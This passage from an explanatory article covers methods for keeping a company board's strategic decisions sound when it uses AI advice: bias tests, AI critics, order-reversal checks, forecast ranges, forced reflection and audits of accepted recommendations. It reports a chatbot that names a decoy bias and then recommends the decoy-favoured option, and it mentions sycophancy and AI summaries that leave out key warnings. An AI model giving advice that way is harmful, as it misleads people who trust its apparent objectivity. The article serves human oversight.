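BIT's own tests of the chatbot suggest why it did harm. When the decoy was present, the chatbot could correctly explain that the decoy pushes people towards the $125 package, then recommend that package as the most logical choice. Without the decoy, it could wrongly call the higher price an anchor and steer people to the cheap option. A director who saw the AI name the bias might reasonably assume its advice was free of that bias.

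The anchoring result is less relevant to strategy than it looks. The chatbot could probably supply the true figure of about 9,900 births a day, but nobody can look up Brazilian scanner sales for 2031. The sunk-cost and outcome results apply better to strategy, because boards also have to ignore money already spent and judge a plan by more than how it turned out.

The reflective chatbot passed on less of the model's judgment, which limited both the benefit and the harm. Its one clear effect was on a moral dilemma that BIT added to the four scenarios, which asked whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a train's track or by pushing a man in front of the train. People's answers to the two versions became more consistent. This isn't necessarily an improvement, since some moral theories treat the two acts differently.

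When BIT took the chatbots away and posed new decoy and sunk-cost problems, the four groups did not differ significantly, so people had apparently not learned to avoid the biases on their own.

The trial's main weakness is that dropout rates differed between groups. Of those without AI, 94% finished, compared with 83% of those with AI on request, 70% with AI by default and 65% with the reflective chatbot. The last two groups took almost ten minutes on average, compared with six for those without AI. BIT calculated that under worst-case assumptions about who left, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

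### AI as critic

Asking AI to argue against the favoured plan counters sycophancy and a group's reluctance to disagree. Boards sometimes give this job to a colleague, but *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people often argue weakly for views they don't hold. It also describes an earlier experiment in which an LLM critic improved groups' risk predictions under certain conditions.

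The benefit may be partly social. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member reported feeling less isolated because of the AI's objections: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Others doubted that the effect on decisions was worth the mental effort. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared an AI that produced counterarguments with one that mediated for dissenters. The counterarguments supported junior members better, while mediation left them less satisfied with the process. Senior members were content either way, so a chair's impression is a poor guide to whether the method works.

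An AI told to object will always find something, so objections alone are weak evidence against a plan. The device maker could ask for the strongest case against each plan in a separate conversation, without revealing which plan it favours, and then compare the cases. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) suggests prompts that also tell the AI to state when its information might be unreliable. Someone still has to check the objections, and an AI that raises mostly procedural points may miss a commercial problem.

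### Reversed orders and second models

Reversing the order of the options shows whether a model's choice depends on the plan itself or only on its place in the list. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) applies this test to Jev, a model that returns choices and scores instead of open-ended text. The test is especially important for such models because other software may act on their output before anyone notices a problem.

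Three plans can be listed in six orders, so testing every order on two models takes 12 runs. If the models always picked the first plan listed, each plan would win four times. If the Poland plan wins 11, its position can't explain the result. The company should set a rule before the test, for instance that fewer than nine wins means no clear favourite. Otherwise, staff may keep running the test until they like the answer.

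This takes little more than computing and some staff time. It can't reveal a bias that both models share, such as one toward distinctive products, or show that both lacked a relevant report. Repeating the question in the same order is also useful, since Everett and colleagues' system sometimes gave different diagnoses for identical cases.

### Ranges instead of single figures

Giving a forecast as a range avoids false precision and gives directors less reason to settle on one number. If the forecast for Brazilian sales is €4 million to €14 million, they can ask whether the company would survive at €4 million.

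There is little direct evidence for this method. The closest test is *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, a study of clinicians in which withholding some predictions limited one kind of error but increased another. The AI in the study withheld exactly the inaccurate predictions, which a real system couldn't do reliably.

Ranges from an LLM may be too narrow, so the company should check them against forecasts with known results. If it collects 20 monthly sales forecasts with 80% ranges, about 16 of the ranges should contain the actual figure. If the ranges were sound and the errors independent, the chance that 10 or fewer would contain it is less than 0.3%. However, a sound range may be too wide to show which option is better.

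### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Doctors and pilots already used checklists and pauses for this purpose, and in 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice. They tested steps such as delaying the AI's suggestion and making people ask for it. The steps reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people disliked the designs that worked best.

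In a newer experiment, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026, *Think Before You Accept*) gave 129 students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal. Four were sound and four contained planted flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Students who had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among those who only clicked accept or reject. The two groups accepted sound suggestions about equally often (86% and 81%, respectively).

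That is about one fewer flawed suggestion per student. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median decision time rose from two minutes to almost five. Many of the reasons were shallow, including "worth adding" for a flawed suggestion, and some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same vague phrase. A company that requires written reasons should therefore read some of them, because people can fill in the form without thinking about the decision.

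The evidence on AI-written plans is weaker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks, including three plans with planted errors. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, some did both, and some did neither.

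The paper concludes that asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but although it worked better than the "what if" question, it wasn't significantly better than having no extra step. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely than the group with no extra step to judge correctly whether a plan contained an error. Doing both exercises didn't help either. People found the "what if" question more helpful, although it worked less well. A planning department should test such a question on its own staff before making it compulsory.

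Too many forced steps can also backfire. The review *Who Does What?* notes that some studies found more automation bias with cognitive forcing, and that doctors can develop alert fatigue. The device maker might require written reasons for choosing a market but not for accepting a spelling correction.

### Auditing agreements

An audit that covers only the cases where staff overrode the AI misses the wrong recommendations they accepted. Many organisations would audit this way because overrides look like exceptions. Suppose staff accept 90 of 100 recommendations and override 10, and that nine of the accepted recommendations were wrong and four of the overrides were mistakes. The audit would find the four mistaken overrides but miss the nine wrong recommendations. It would also teach staff that agreeing with the AI is safer than overriding it.

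Auditing recommendations that people accepted counters this pressure and can expose habitual approval. The auditor should judge the original evidence before learning what the AI recommended. If 5% of accepted recommendations contain a serious error, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. At two hours each, 60 audits take 120 hours, and the auditor may still miss an error.

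Checking every decision quickly is a poor substitute for checking some carefully. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look at borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. An audit can also focus on these, but it should include some random cases because nobody knows all the weaknesses in advance. The device maker makes few enough major strategic choices to audit them all, and it can sample the smaller decisions.

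### One planning cycle from start to finish

The device maker can combine these methods within the ten days it allowed before it had AI.

| Day | What people do | What this counters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Directors agree how much growth and safety matter, and staff write a brief that names no favourite | Hidden weights and sycophancy |
| 2 | Staff circulate facts they compiled without AI, and each director privately records a preferred plan, a sales estimate and a confidence level | Anchoring |
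| 3–4 | AI summarises the 60 reports and drafts a shortlist, and a planner checks what it left out | Omitted facts and options |
| 5 | AI writes the case for and against each plan, with ranges. Two models rank the plans in every order, and staff seal the result | The pull of a recommendation, false precision and order effects |
| 6–8 | Directors read the arguments, phone hospitals and record a second judgment | Haste and deference |
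| 9 | AI argues against each plan, and directors answer the strongest objections in writing | Reluctance to disagree |
| 10 | The board discusses the plans, opens the ranking, records final judgments with reasons and votes | Unnoticed influence from the ranking |

On day 2, four of the seven directors prefer the Brazilian factory and three the Polish distributor. The planner then finds that the AI's summary omitted the warning about late-paying hospitals and that its shortlist excluded the €5.1 million joint venture. The planner restores the warning and replaces the weakest plan with the joint venture.

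By day 8, two directors have switched their preference from Brazil to Poland, both citing the late payments. On day 10 the directors see the sealed ranking, which puts Poland first in 10 of 12 runs, and a third director switches. When the chair asks why, the director can point only to the ranking. The board chooses Poland by six votes to one, and would have chosen it by five to two without that switch.

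The extra work might take each director an hour and the planner two days. Directors may also dislike leaving a written record of views they later abandoned, especially if a court or a rival could obtain it. The company should decide who may read the record before anyone writes in it.

### What the record can show

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe an auditable chain from source data through recommendation and decision to the eventual effects. For the device maker, each entry would contain:

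- the plans considered, and the reports and plans left out
- the models, prompts and rankings
- each director's judgment, confidence and reasons at each stage
- the decision, and later its results

The company can then calculate two rates:

adoption rate = decisions that adopted the AI's first-ranked plan / all decisions with an AI ranking

change rate = first judgments that differed from the AI's plan but later matched it / all first judgments that differed from it

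The first judgment is essential. As *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) explains, when a choice matches a recommendation and nobody recorded an earlier view, it is unclear whether the AI influenced the choice. Suppose two companies each record 20 decisions, using the majority view of the board:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Board already preferred the AI's plan and adopted it | 15 | 6 |
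| Board preferred another plan, then switched to the AI's | 3 | 12 |
| Board preferred another plan and kept it | 2 | 2 |
| Adoption rate | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Change rate | 3 of 5 (60%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |

Both companies adopted the AI's plan 90% of the time, but Company A's board changed its mind in 3 decisions, while Company B's board did so in 12. A high adoption rate can mean that the directors and the AI reached the same conclusion from the same evidence.

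Even Company B's switches don't prove undue influence. If the AI found a contract clause that the directors had missed, they were right to change their minds. Some switches may have nothing to do with the AI. In the Polish decision, two of the three directors who switched did so because of a warning the AI had omitted, so the record needs to include directors' reasons as well as their votes. The influence would look undue if directors switched just as readily when the advice was poor, or if their choice changed whenever staff reversed the order of the plans.

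The record can also understate the AI's influence. If directors form their first judgments from an AI-written summary, the AI may already have steered them, and the change rate won't show it. Staff therefore compile the facts for day 2 without AI.

A comparison with decisions made without AI would help with both problems. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), researchers withheld AI advice from each clinician on one randomly chosen case. This let them compare how often clinicians agreed with the AI's advice when they saw it and when they didn't. The device maker could do the same with smaller decisions. The AI would rank the plans, but the people choosing wouldn't see the ranking or any AI-written material. If they pick the AI's first plan 75% of the time without its advice and 90% of the time with it, the advice accounts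 for roughly 15 of those 90 percentage points.

Companies make too few major strategic choices for a change rate to be precise. Company A's rate of three in five, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. For such choices, the directors' written reasons will usually be more informative than the percentage.
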